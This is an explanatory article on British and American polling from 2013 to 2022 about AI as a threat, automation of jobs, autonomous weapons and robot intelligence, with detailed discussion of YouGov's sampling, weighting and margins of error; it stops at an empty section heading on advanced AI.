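# YouGov polling on robots and AI as a threat in Britain and America, 2015–2022

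## The warnings about AI and how YouGov polls

YouGov is a British polling company that has run online surveys in the United Kingdom since 2000 and in the United States since 2006. In the ten years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, YouGov asked adults in both countries about robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The questions covered lost jobs, weapons that pick their own targets, machines cleverer than people, and the possibility of AI ending the human race.

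The answers matter today mostly as a pre-ChatGPT baseline for comparing later opinion. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare because most pollsters ask a question once and move on. It counts two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources that track American attitudes over time, but the charted results of both start only in January 2021. In Britain, YouGov (2023) used its own polls from 2016 and early 2022 to show how fears of extinction by AI had changed since ChatGPT appeared. Whether the older figures are good enough for such comparisons depends on what YouGov asked and how it recruited respondents.

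### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, warned about AI several times in 2014, and in October he called it "our biggest existential threat". On 2 December the BBC broadcast an interview in which the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports his reasoning that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

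In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it alongside many AI researchers. In July the institute published a second letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

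This news prompted at least one YouGov poll. YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) appeared thirteen days after the Hawking interview and reported whether Americans agreed with his prediction. This early poll therefore measured American opinion while Hawking's warning was still fresh, and nobody knows how the same people would have answered a month earlier.

The polls on autonomous weapons have a different origin. Campaigners against "killer robots" organised in spring 2013, and that May the UN Human Rights Council received a report calling for a moratorium. *Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), an American survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, dates from the same month. *'Killer robots' expected by 2033* (Jordan, 2013) described a British poll that November. Both polls preceded the warnings from Musk and Hawking and the letters.

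### From panel to published table

YouGov draws its respondents from an online panel of people who have signed up to answer its surveys. Any adult can join. YouGov recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites, records each new member's age, education and similar details, and pays members in points that they can exchange for small sums, as YouGov's *Methodology* explains. For each poll, YouGov invites a group of members whose make-up matches the population, and only those invited can answer. The company calls this active sampling. The British Polling Council's *A Quick Guide for Journalists* (2023) tells reporters to ignore polls that lack this restriction and let anyone vote.

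YouGov fills quotas for its surveys in Britain. According to *The Sample*, a technical note on the company's methods, its software checks every half hour which surveys still need people and works out how many invitations to send. Anyone who follows an invitation after the intended survey has closed goes to a different one.

After the interviews, YouGov weights the responses so that the sample matches the population, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. According to Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods*, it weights in the United Kingdom by age, gender, social class, region, education, vote at the last election and vote in the 2016 referendum on the European Union, and sometimes by interest in politics. YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022), the tables from a January 2022 poll of adults in England, Scotland and Wales ("GB adults"), shows that YouGov counted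 the 162 respondents aged 18 to 24 as 190 people and the 482 aged 65 or over as 407. On average, each younger respondent counted as about 1.17 people and each older one as about 0.84.

YouGov then publishes the tables, with the question wording, dates, sample size and each subgroup's answers. It belongs to the British Polling Council, whose members commit to publishing these details, though the Council says that membership is not a mark of quality.

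The American operation selects people by another route, sample matching. YouGov's *Sampling Methodology* (2026) describes it in much the same terms as YouGov's *Sampling Methodology* (2018). YouGov starts from a detailed picture of the adult population, usually the American Community Survey, a very large government survey. From it YouGov draws a random target sample. It cannot interview these people, since it has no way to contact most of them, so for each one it looks for the most similar person available in its own panel. Similarity here is a weighted sum of differences:

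$$D(i,j)=\sum_k w_k\,d_k(x_{ik},x_{jk})$$

where *i* is a person in the target sample, *j* a panel member, *d* the difference between them on one trait *k* such as age or education, and *w* the importance YouGov gives that trait. The panel member with the smallest *D* stands in for the person in the target sample.

YouGov interviews more people than it needs and discards the worst matches. For a 2018 survey on AI, it interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Methodology*. To weight those 2,000, it used a statistical model to estimate, from traits such as age, race and schooling, how likely a record was to come from the population file rather than the panel. YouGov sorted the records into ten bands by that likelihood and weighted each band to match its share of the population file. Finally, it adjusted the weights to match the 2016 presidential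 vote and combinations of gender, age, race and education.

Matching works only if panel members and other people with the same traits would, on average, give the same answers. For example, two women of sixty may have the same schooling, race and voting record, but only one of them answers internet surveys for points. YouGov has to assume that differences in opinion about AI average out across many such pairs. It considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on so many traits, but concedes that it could never match on computer use, since every panel member has some experience with computers. This is a bigger problem for a poll about intelligent machines than for one about party loyalty, where it hardly matters.

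### Daily questions, client surveys and trackers

On most weekdays YouGov asks a large sample a few topical questions and publishes weighted results by the next weekday. Visitors to its website can also answer and watch a running count, but YouGov leaves their answers out of the final figures, according to the American edition of YouGov's *Methodology*. Unless YouGov repeats a daily question, the results show the level of opinion at one time but not a trend.

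When YouGov runs a survey for a client, the client commissions the questions and decides whether and how to publish the answers, so readers may get only the client's headline findings, without the full question wording and tables. The political scientist Charli Carpenter describes in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* how she put her 2013 questions about autonomous weapons on YouGov's Omnibus, a regular survey on which clients can buy space. The British Science Association, a charity that promotes science, commissioned a survey on robots and AI in 2016, which Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported on 11 March. Six days later, Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) complained that the association had provided no link to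 the full survey.

YouGov's trackers repeat a question in the same words at regular intervals. YouGov polls between 1,001 and 1,085 American adults twice a year for *Robot intelligence*, and about 2,000 British adults for its counterpart, *How intelligent Brits think robots are*. It has asked Britons about the causes of human extinction less regularly. It first asked that question on 11–12 September 2016, according to *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* (Field, 2016). Two weeks later, *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (Curtis, 2016) presented the results as a comment on an American presidential debate, which the respondents could not have seen. YouGov asked the question again in January 2022, and once more after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, for *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries*.

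### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by chance. The margin of error is the range within which chance usually leaves a result:

$$\text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of respondents who gave an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. The factor 1.96 widens the range so that it contains the truth in 95 samples out of 100. For a result of 27% from 1,000 people,

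$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.27\times0.73}{1000}}=1.96\times0.0140=0.0275$$

or about 2.8 percentage points, so the range runs from roughly 24% to 30%. The margin is widest at 50%, where it reaches 3.1 points for the same sample. It grows quickly in small groups: at 50%, the 162 young adults in the British poll of January 2022 have a margin of nearly 8 points.

Weighting increases the margin of error somewhat, because a sample in which some people count for much more than others contains less information than its size suggests. A standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights and their average is 1. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a set of American tables, reports 1,145 respondents and weights with a standard deviation of 0.858. Without the correction, the margin at 50% is 2.9 points. The correction multiplies this by 1.32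 to give 3.8 points, the figure YouGov printed. With equally uneven weights, the margin on 27% from 1,000 people would be 3.6 points instead of 2.8. The British tables of January 2022 don't give a margin.

The difference between two polls has a wider margin of error than either poll's result, because chance affects both. Sturgis and Kuha (2018), in *‘New poll suggests…’*, give a margin of 4.4 points for two random samples of 1,000 with results near 50%.

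### What the formula leaves out

All of this arithmetic assumes a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, but people who never joined YouGov's panel have no chance of being selected. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, therefore says in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin does not apply to opt-in online surveys. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* says that any such figure for an opt-in sample has to rest on modelling assumptions. The Huffington Post, which ran polls jointly with YouGov, left YouGov's margin out of its reports for a time.

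YouGov still prints a margin of error on its American polls, but warns that it covers only chance in sampling and that weighting cannot correct for traits the weights leave out. Its defenders answer that almost no sample of people is really random, as Good Authority's *Straight talk about polling* argues. YouGov makes a similar point about telephone polls, where typically fewer than one person in ten responds. That is fair as far as it goes, but it is also a reason to distrust other pollsters' margins. More constructively, Sturgis and Kuha repeatedly draw new samples from a poll's actual respondents and measure how much the result changes, which gives a usable range for chance variation without treating the original sample as random.

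No such method can detect a panel that is biased in the same direction every time, and this bias may well be the larger source of error. When Pew Research Center (2023) compared online samples with 28 known facts about American adults, opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and randomly recruited panels by 2.6. Pew combined several opt-in samples, so 5.8 is not an estimate of YouGov's error. In its review of the 2015 British election, YouGov traced about 2.3 points of a 3.7-point error to a sample with too few people over 70 and an unrepresentative level of political interest.

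An election can show that a poll was wrong, but there is no official count of how many people believe AI threatens humanity, so a lean in the panel on that subject could go unnoticed for years. If the lean stays constant, subtracting an earlier result from a later one removes it, so a repeated question can measure change better than it measures the level. For the levels, the margin of error of 3 points either way is best read as a minimum.

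The main polls from 2013 to 2022 follow. In the American poll on technology and work (YouGov, 2015), YouGov asked only 642 of the 1,000 respondents, mainly people in work or looking for it, about losing their own jobs. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported the 2018 survey in *Artificial Intelligence*. A dash means YouGov's article gives no sample size.

| Date | Country | Sponsor | Sample | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
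| 10–12 May 2013 | United States | University of Massachusetts Amherst | 1,000 adults | Autonomous weapons |
| Published 16 November 2013 | Britain | YouGov | — | Autonomous weapons and future warfare |
| Published 15 December 2014 | United States | YouGov | — | Hawking's warning; prospects of full AI |
| 20–22 July 2015 | United States | YouGov | 1,000 adults | Technology and jobs |
| Reported 11 March 2016 | Britain | British Science Association | More than 2,000 adults | Robots and AI: jobs, trust, survival of humanity |
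| 11–12 September 2016 | Britain | YouGov | 1,581 adults | Causes of human extinction |
| 6–14 June 2018 | United States | Center for the Governance of AI | 2,000 adults | Attitudes to AI and its governance |
| From 7 January 2021, twice a year | United States | YouGov (tracker) | 1,001–1,085 adults each time | Robot and human intelligence |
| From 14 January 2021, twice a year | United States | YouGov (tracker) | Working adults | Automation of one's own job |
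| 21–23 January 2022 | Britain | YouGov | 1,747 adults | Causes of human extinction (repeat) |
| Early 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | Britain | YouGov | — | Causes of human extinction (repeat) |

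## Single polls on AI as a threat and on jobs

In December 2014, in its earliest poll on AI as a danger to humanity, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with Hawking's prediction that AI could lead to the end of humanity. 27% said it probably would, 50% said it probably would not, and 23% took neither side. Among people under 30, 38% thought AI probably would end humanity, compared with 17% of those over 65. YouGov's article gives no sample size, but its poll of 1,000 Americans the following July had about 180 people in each of the youngest and oldest groups. With groups of that size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 9 points, so the 21-point gap is probably real.

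Hawking had said that AI "could" end the human race, but the poll's answer options were about whether it probably would. Someone who agreed with Hawking that extinction was possible, but thought it unlikely, had to choose "probably would not". The 27% therefore endorsed a stronger claim than his.

In the same poll, 78% of respondents thought scientists were at least somewhat likely to develop full AI some day, and 68% thought this at least somewhat likely in their own lifetime, though only 21% called that very likely. Even if the 22% who did not call full AI likely all doubted Hawking, more than half of the doubters expected full AI and thought humanity would probably survive it.

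The British Science Association's survey followed in March 2016. According to Robohub, 36% of the public saw AI as "a threat to the long term survival of humanity". That phrase comes from the association's headline findings, and the question may have been worded differently. In the same survey, 62% would not trust robots to fly commercial aircraft and 53% would not trust them to perform surgery, but 70% wanted them to monitor crops and 45% wanted them to fly unmanned military aircraft.

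On 18 October 2018, YouGov (2018) asked 2,200 adults in Great Britain how likely they thought it that AI "could develop a will of its own, in conflict with ours". In total, 46% chose one of the two "likely" answers (13% and 33%), and the rest thought it unlikely or did not know. The question does not mention extinction or harm, so respondents could answer "likely" without expecting AI to be dangerous.

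### Why the three results are not a trend

In date order, the results were 27%, 36% and 46%, but differences in wording alone, rather than growing fear, might have produced this whole rise of almost ten points every two years. The first poll was also American, while the other two were British. The first named a famous physicist and asked for a prediction, the second apparently asked whether people believed a statement, and the third asked how likely it was that something could happen. Saying that AI probably would end humanity takes more conviction than calling it a threat, which in turn takes more than saying that it could develop a will of its own.

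Pew Research Center warns in its guidance on questionnaires that even small differences in wording can change answers substantially. Two American surveys listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls, illustrate this. In 2017 the polling company Morning Consult found that 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. A year later the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that only 32% agreed with the milder claim that AI was a threat to humans at all, and 24% did not.

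Much of this 18-point gap comes from people who took no side. Among those who did, 62% saw a threat in the first survey and 57% in the second, a difference of 5 points. Asking people to agree or disagree may also have raised the first figure, because some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are given. Pollsters call this acquiescence bias, and Langer Research, an American polling firm, lists it among the common questionnaire problems that can spoil an otherwise solid survey.

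Robohub made a similar mistake with the British Science Association's figure. It combined the 36% who saw a threat with the 64% of Europeans who had a generally positive view of robots in a late 2014 EU survey, and remarked that together they accounted for just about everyone. The two groups answered different questions in different surveys, and a person can like robots and still fear for humanity's long-term survival.

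### The same fear by telephone

A better check on the 27% is a telephone poll of 1,005 American adults that Monmouth University, in New Jersey, conducted between 30 March and 2 April 2015. Interviewers asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Of the respondents, 16% were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, 44% in all. The two polls were only a few months apart, so a real change in opinion is unlikely to explain most of the 17-point difference.

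Undecided respondents explain nearly half of the gap between the two polls. In YouGov's poll, 23% took neither side, compared with 1% in Monmouth's, where interviewers recorded "don't know" only if people volunteered it. Without the undecided, the figures are 35% for YouGov and 44% for Monmouth. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because Monmouth asked about worry, and people can worry about a disaster they consider improbable.

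YouGov's panel also leaves out people who never go online, but Monmouth's results suggest that this has only a small effect. Among the 10% of Monmouth's respondents who did not rely on computers and technology at all, 56% were worried, compared with 36% of those who relied on them a great deal. Removing the 10% would lower the overall share who were worried in Monmouth's poll by only about one point.

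The age pattern is harder to reconcile. YouGov headlined its article "Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse", but this doesn't hold for Monmouth's way of asking. In Monmouth's earlier poll, 42% of people aged 18 to 34 were worried, 43% of those aged 35 to 54, and 49% of those aged 55 and over, differences small enough to be due to chance. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question in early 2023, the figures were 46%, 55% and 61%, with the oldest clearly the most worried. Perhaps young people find it easier to believe that AI could become so powerful, while older people worry more about whatever chance they see.

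Monmouth's second poll also made its first much more useful, because together they show how opinion changed. Total worry about human existence rose from 44% to 55%. With 805 respondents in the second poll, chance would usually account for a difference of less than 5 points. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy barely moved, from 72% to 73%, so Americans had not become gloomier about every aspect of AI. YouGov's 27% and 46% and the British Science Association's 36% have no comparable repeat poll.

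### Who worried about losing a job

Comparisons within one poll are safer than comparisons between polls, because everyone answers the same question at about the same time. The American poll of 20–22 July 2015 allows such comparisons. YouGov asked people who were working or looking for work how worried they were "that you might lose a job because advancing technology might make it obsolete". Of these, 8% were very worried, 11% somewhat worried and 17% a little worried, while 54% were not worried at all and 10% were unsure.

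Of respondents with family incomes under $40,000, 47% were at least a little worried, compared with 33% in both the $40,000 to $80,000 group and the group above $80,000. The 14-point gap between the lowest and highest groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Those groups had 183 and 164 respondents, so the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points before allowing for weighting.

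Many readers saw different figures for these results. Rosoff, in *What makes people more scared of losing jobs to tech?*, reported that 57% of the lowest income group and 37% of the highest were worried, citing a chart by the data company Statista. Subtracting the percentage who were "not worried at all" from 100 gives these figures, but it wrongly counts everyone who was unsure as worried. This adds 10 points for the lowest income group and 4 for the highest, which widens the gap between them by 6 points.

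YouGov then asked all respondents to choose between two priorities. Just over half (52%) chose protecting jobs, even if that slowed innovation, and 26% chose advancing technologically over keeping unemployment low. Answers again varied by income. The poorest group preferred jobs by 62% to 18%, while the richest preferred technology by 45% to 36%. Support for protecting jobs was lower when YouGov asked about a specific case. Only 32% agreed that cities should limit companies such as Uber to protect the livelihoods of traditional taxi drivers, and 41% disagreed. The 52% figure is therefore poor evidence of support for any particular measure.

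Three years later, YouGov asked British workers a differently worded question. It surveyed 1,092 GB adults in paid work on 23–24 July 2018. The Fabian Society, a left-wing think tank, commissioned the survey with the trade union Community for its *Workers and technology* (2018). Asked to think about the next ten years, 23% agreed that they were worried that their current job would no longer be needed, and 59% disagreed. Responses differed little between the middle-class and working-class occupational grades that British pollsters use, whereas worry in the American poll had varied with income.

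The 23% who agreed with the statement were workers, and the statement did not mention robots or the seizing of jobs. YouGov later wrote, however, that a quarter of "Brits" worried that robots would seize their jobs within a decade. Before each group of questions, the workers had read that new technologies would change existing jobs, automate some tasks and create new roles. The mention of new roles may have reassured some of them.

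Two more questions from this survey show how much wording can affect people's answers. When YouGov offered a scale from very positive to very negative, 20% of workers expected technology to have a negative effect on their job and 44% a positive one. When it asked whether they were worried about their job changing for the worse, 37% agreed. People can worry about something they don't expect to happen, and they agree easily with statements, so neither figure is the true level of pessimism.

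YouGov's own daily questions sometimes opened with a forecast. In December 2016, YouGov (2016) told 4,509 GB adults that the Governor of the Bank of England had suggested robots could put 15 million people out of work, and then asked whether a robot could replace them in their own job within thirty years. Two months later, YouGov (2017) asked 10,020 GB adults whether their view was closer to the fear of huge job losses or to the belief that technology always creates more jobs than it destroys. The 2016 question may have made respondents more worried about robots because it gave them an alarming forecast without the counter-argument.

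The American result on dependence on robots, published about 2019, has a similar weakness. YouGov reported that 62% of adults agreed that people should "stop depending so much on robots" for help, while 25% disagreed. Agreement was higher among people earning less than $50,000 (67%) than among those earning $90,000 or more (55%), and among conservatives (71%) than liberals (51%). YouGov's article connects the result with robots taking over the labour market, but the statement doesn't mention work. Its wording also implies that people already depend on robots too much. In the same article, 62% agreed that AI would help humans with most of their daily tasks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% agreed with both statements. They may have had mixed feelings, or some may have been inclined to agree with any statement.

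### Other people's jobs

In two polls, YouGov asked Americans about work in general and about their own jobs. In July 2016, YouGov (2016) reported that 83% thought robots would eventually be able to do many of the tasks humans do. About 70% believed that most people would then lose their livelihood while the robots' owners grew incredibly wealthy, and only 8% expected abundant free time for everyone. Yet around 70% were not very worried, or not worried at all, about becoming obsolete at their own workplace, even in twenty years' time.

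YouGov (2017) found a similar pattern in a poll published the following August. In it, 71% of Americans believed robots would take jobs away, but 66% said a robot couldn't do their own job. (In the article's headline, this becomes the weaker claim that machines couldn't do it "better than them".) Midwesterners were the most likely to expect robots to take jobs, at 77%, but 68% of them still thought a robot couldn't do their own job. Most of these opinions were not based on experience, since 78% of Americans had never seen a robot in person.

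If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of them held both views in the 2017 poll, and at least about 40% did in the 2016 poll. These minimums are the sum of the two shares minus 100%.

The belief that robots will take jobs and the belief that one's own job is safe can both be correct. If robots took three jobs in ten, everyone who expected robots to take jobs would be right, and so would any of the other seven workers in ten who expected to keep theirs. The 2016 questions also differed in timescale and subject, since one was about what would happen to jobs eventually and the other was about how worried people were for their own job over a couple of decades. A worker may be calm because she expects to retire or retrain. In the Fabian Society's survey, 73% were confident that they could update their skills if technology affected their job.

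Pew Research Center (2016) came closer to a fair test by using the same period for both questions. In its survey of 2,001 American adults in June and July 2015, 65% expected robots and computers to do much of the work now done by humans within fifty years, while 80% of workers expected their own job or occupation to still exist then. The contrast therefore remains even with the same time limit. In a 2017 Pew survey, three in ten workers thought it at least somewhat likely that robots or computers would mostly do their own job within their lifetime. If they were right, an enormous amount of human work would be lost.

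YouGov's *Six in ten expect more jobs will be lost to robotics* reports a survey of British workers from May 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It gives the most direct evidence that workers can expect automation to reduce jobs overall without worrying about their own. In the survey, 62% expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created, but 59% thought humans would still mainly do jobs like theirs in thirty years, and 25% thought machines would. Only 14% were worried about their current job. Among those who expected a net loss of jobs, 65% were not worried about their own career.

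Testing whether workers underestimate their own risk requires an outside measure of that risk. The British innovation foundation Nesta attempted this with a YouGov survey of people in jobs it considered highly automatable, such as waiting tables, cleaning and driving buses. Computer Weekly's *Two-thirds of workers at risk of robot-driven redundancy are unaware* reports that 68% of them did not believe automation would happen in the next decade. Nesta's list of vulnerable jobs was itself a forecast, and the survey could not show whether it was better than the workers' own. The article nevertheless treats their answer as ignorance of a known danger.

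Since capable AI arrived, people have continued to expect job losses in general more than the loss of their own jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. In Britain, six in ten people told King's College London in 2026 that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and they were somewhat less concerned about their own. These pollsters asked different questions, so their results cannot show whether the gap between the two fears has narrowed since 2016. The gap remained in July 2026, when Capelouto (2026), in *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*, described a survey by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy in which Americans expected robots to start taking people's jobs within five years, but not their own.

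## Surveys on killer robots, machine minds and advanced AI

A survey experiment can show how much of a gap in answers comes from the wording of the question, which comparing separate polls cannot do. The researcher writes two versions of a question, and a computer randomly assigns one to each respondent, so the two groups should have about the same mix of ages, politics and temperaments. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the cause. Charli Carpenter used this design in a May 2013 survey, for which YouGov interviewed 1,000 American adults.

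### The label "killer robots"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban on autonomous weapons. People who say they oppose these weapons may only be reacting to the phrase "killer robots", which comes from science fiction. To test this, Carpenter used two versions of each question, and *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* gives both.

For the first question, respondents read that humans pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". They were then asked how they felt about the trend toward using completely autonomous weapons in war, which one version called "robotic weapons" and the other "lethal robots". The second question asked about support for "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" or, in the other wording, "the Campaign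 to Stop Killer Robots". Everyone read that the campaign wanted a global treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life.

Overall, 55% opposed the weapons (39% strongly and 16% somewhat), 26% favoured them and 18% were unsure. Respondents supported the campaign to ban them by 53% to 19%, with 28% unsure. Carpenter found no significant difference between the wordings and concluded that people feared taking humans out of the decision, whatever the weapons were called.

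Carpenter's finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest effect from the phrase "killer robots". The margin of error of 3.6 points applies to the whole sample. If each version went to half the respondents, the margin on the difference between the halves is twice as large, 7.2 points, so the phrase could have added five points to support for a ban without producing a significant result. It clearly did not create most of that support, which would have required a far larger gap. But only the second question used the phrase, and respondents had already read a fairly chilling description of the weapons by then. The experiment therefore tested what the phrase adds to that description, whereas a newspaper headline usually comes without one.

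Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she quotes several who had answered "not sure" but sounded hostile, including one who feared "the terminator in real life". She argues that most of the undecided would prefer caution. She may be right, but a few selected quotations cannot show how many of the 18% felt this way. Among the supporters whose answers she had coded, the most common reason was that the weapons would protect American troops. Yet military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. The finding about active-duty troops is uncertain because they make up roughly half a percent of American adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about five.

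Campaigners had a legal reason to care about such figures. Under a clause in the old treaties on the laws of war, people in situations the written rules don't cover remain protected by principles that include "the requirements of the public conscience". As openDemocracy recounts, Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, had invoked this clause in November 2012 to argue that widespread revulsion was a ground for a ban. More than a quarter of Carpenter's respondents had no view on the campaign, which limits what her poll can show about the public conscience, although polling is an obvious way to look for one.

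The British were about as undecided that November. YouGov found that 44% supported Britain signing an international agreement to ban fully autonomous weapons, 27% opposed it and 30% didn't know. Liberal Democrat voters favoured a ban by 61% to 21%, while supporters of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) split 36% to 35%. Excluding the undecided, 62% of the British supported a ban, while 74% of the Americans in the earlier survey supported the campaign. This gap may reflect the different questions rather than a difference between the two countries. The Americans had read about citizen groups trying to keep humans in charge of killing, while the British were asked about committing their own country to a treaty.

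YouGov also found that 54% of Britons expected robots to fight in many battles within twenty years, by 2033. The published totals do not show how many of them also wanted a ban on such weapons.

### Weapons polls after the 2015 letter

Between the open letter of July 2015 and ChatGPT's release, YouGov does not appear to have published a poll asking Britons or Americans whether they opposed killer robots or would ban them. In October 2019, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had YouGov ask people in ten European countries, not including Britain, whether their country should work towards an international ban. Almost three in four said yes, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

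YouGov returned to the subject in the United States after ChatGPT's release, asking whether it was morally acceptable for a military AI robot to be able to decide whether to kill someone. It found that 58% thought this unacceptable and 21% thought it acceptable. Among adults under 45, 32% thought it acceptable. This is some evidence that a majority of Americans still disliked the idea, but the difference from Carpenter's 55% cannot be read as a three-point change.

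For the years in between, the best figures come from another company, Ipsos, which the campaign also commissioned. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019) reports an online survey from 26 November to 7 December 2018, with about 1,000 respondents each in Britain and America. Ipsos began the question by telling respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons, and distinguished them from drones, whose targets humans select. In Britain, 54% opposed their use in war and 21% supported it. In America, 52% opposed it and 24% supported it.

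The American results are within three points of Carpenter's from five and a half years earlier. This similarity is weak evidence that the letter and the campaign had changed nothing, because the pollster and wording were different and Ipsos interviewed nobody over 64. Across the 26 countries, opposition was highest, at 68%, among people aged 50 to 64, the oldest group interviewed. If older Americans and Britons follow the same pattern, opposition among all adults was somewhat higher than Ipsos's figures.

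Ipsos had asked a nearly identical question in January 2017, which gives a better measure of change. Opposition in America rose by 7 points. Human Rights Watch quoted its arms campaigner Mary Wareham as saying that public sentiment was "hardening", but its country-by-country account implies that opposition in Britain fell by a point or two. Ipsos puts its uncertainty for a sample of 1,000, after allowing for weighting, at 5 points either way. The uncertainty for a difference between two such samples is about 7 points, so even the American rise is at the edge of what chance could produce. The international average rose mainly because of increases in places such as China, up 24 points, and Turkey, up 21.

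Ipsos polled on the subject again in the winter of 2020–21 and, for Lex International, in autumn 2024. By then it was interviewing Britons and Americans up to the age of 74, so anyone extending the series also has to account for a change in the population surveyed.

None of the questions from 2013 to 2018 mentioned an enemy that already had the weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup survey that raised that possibility. At first 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when they were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. Zhang and Dafoe report an experiment in the June 2018 American survey on attitudes to AI and its governance. Telling people about the risks of an AI arms race with China slightly reduced their support for more American investment in military AI,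 while a nationalist message and a message about AI's threat to humanity made no detectable difference. Opposition to autonomous weapons in the abstract is therefore a poor predictor of what people would accept in a contest with a rival.

### Robots' intelligence and feelings

In 2018, YouGov asked Britons how robots compared with people. Unlike the weapons polls, this one did not describe the machines, and respondents seem to have had very different ones in mind.

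One in five (21%) thought robots had already overtaken human intelligence, 38% expected them to do so in future, and 20% thought they never would. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely than those aged 55 and over to think robots were already ahead (26% against 18%) or would be in future (48% against 35%), and less likely to say it would never happen (12% against 26%).

While 59% of Britons thought robots already were or would one day be cleverer than people, only 34% thought robots could form emotional relationships with humans, either already (6%) or in future (28%). Another 45% said robots would never do so. Age made even more difference on this question, with 45% of those aged 18 to 24 expecting such relationships in future, compared with 19% of those aged 55 and over.

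YouGov also gave respondents a list of technologies and asked which they would call robots:

| Technology | Examples given | Counted as a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Machine automation | Driverless cars, automated vacuum cleaners | 61% |
| Machines that provide companionship | Alexa, Siri | 49% |
| Machines that follow non-verbal commands | GPS devices | 23% |
| Machine-assisted technology | Self-checkouts, cash machines | 22% |
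| None of these | | 18% |

This makes the 21% hard to interpret. Someone thinking of a GPS device can fairly say that it already finds routes better than most drivers, while someone thinking of a robot vacuum cleaner will be less impressed. YouGov's article gives neither the fieldwork dates nor the sample size, so the margins of error on the age gaps are unknown, although gaps as wide as 26 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

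### Robot souls, robot rights and LaMDA

In June 2022 Google placed its engineer Blake Lemoine on paid leave after he published conversations with LaMDA, its language model for dialogue, and claimed that it was sentient. Critics quickly disagreed, and Google in effect dismissed his conclusion. Spencer (2022), writing that week for the religious think tank Theos, cited a newly published YouGov survey as evidence that the public sided with Google. He wrote that, by public opinion, LaMDA would not qualify as a person "today or indeed ever".

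Theos and the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion commissioned the survey. *Spiritual Silicon* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) reports that YouGov questioned 5,153 UK adults between 5 May and 13 June 2021, a year before the public debate over whether Google's LaMDA had feelings. The paper, dated 23 May 2022, also predates that debate.

In the survey, 5% agreed and 75% disagreed with the statement "I believe that one day robots will have a soul", while 17% agreed and 56% disagreed with "I believe that one day we will have to extend human rights to robots". In the questionnaire Theos published, these statements appear in the same block as others on cloning oneself, cryogenic freezing and a pill that would make people good. The survey did not ask whether machines could be conscious or sentient.

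"Soul" is a bad substitute for "consciousness", because a religious believer may reject robot souls on the grounds that only humans have souls, while an atheist may reject them on the grounds that nothing does. The atheist might still accept that a machine could be conscious. Waite and Spencer's results fit this explanation. The people most likely to reject robot souls strongly were those who strongly agreed that humans are "at heart spiritual beings" and those who strongly disagreed. The 75% therefore combines at least two groups who could have answered a question about LaMDA differently.

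The statement on rights avoids the religious difficulty, but people might agree with it without thinking that robots feel anything, because they expect society to grant robots rights for legal convenience or under pressure. Agreement was higher among men (21%) than women (13%) and reached 27% among under-30s. It also rose with scientific education, from 11% of people with no science qualification to 26% of those with a master's degree in science, though that group had only 233 people.

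More people were open to having an artificial companion. In *Drivers? Doctors? Friends?*, a second paper from the same survey, Waite and Spencer report that 20% would consider getting an AI companion in the future and 53% would not. Men were about twice as likely as women to consider it (28% to 13%). Waite and Spencer say they cannot tell whether people were imagining a humanoid robot, a robot pet or something like Alexa, and the same uncertainty affects YouGov's 2018 poll.

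### A definition of advanced AI

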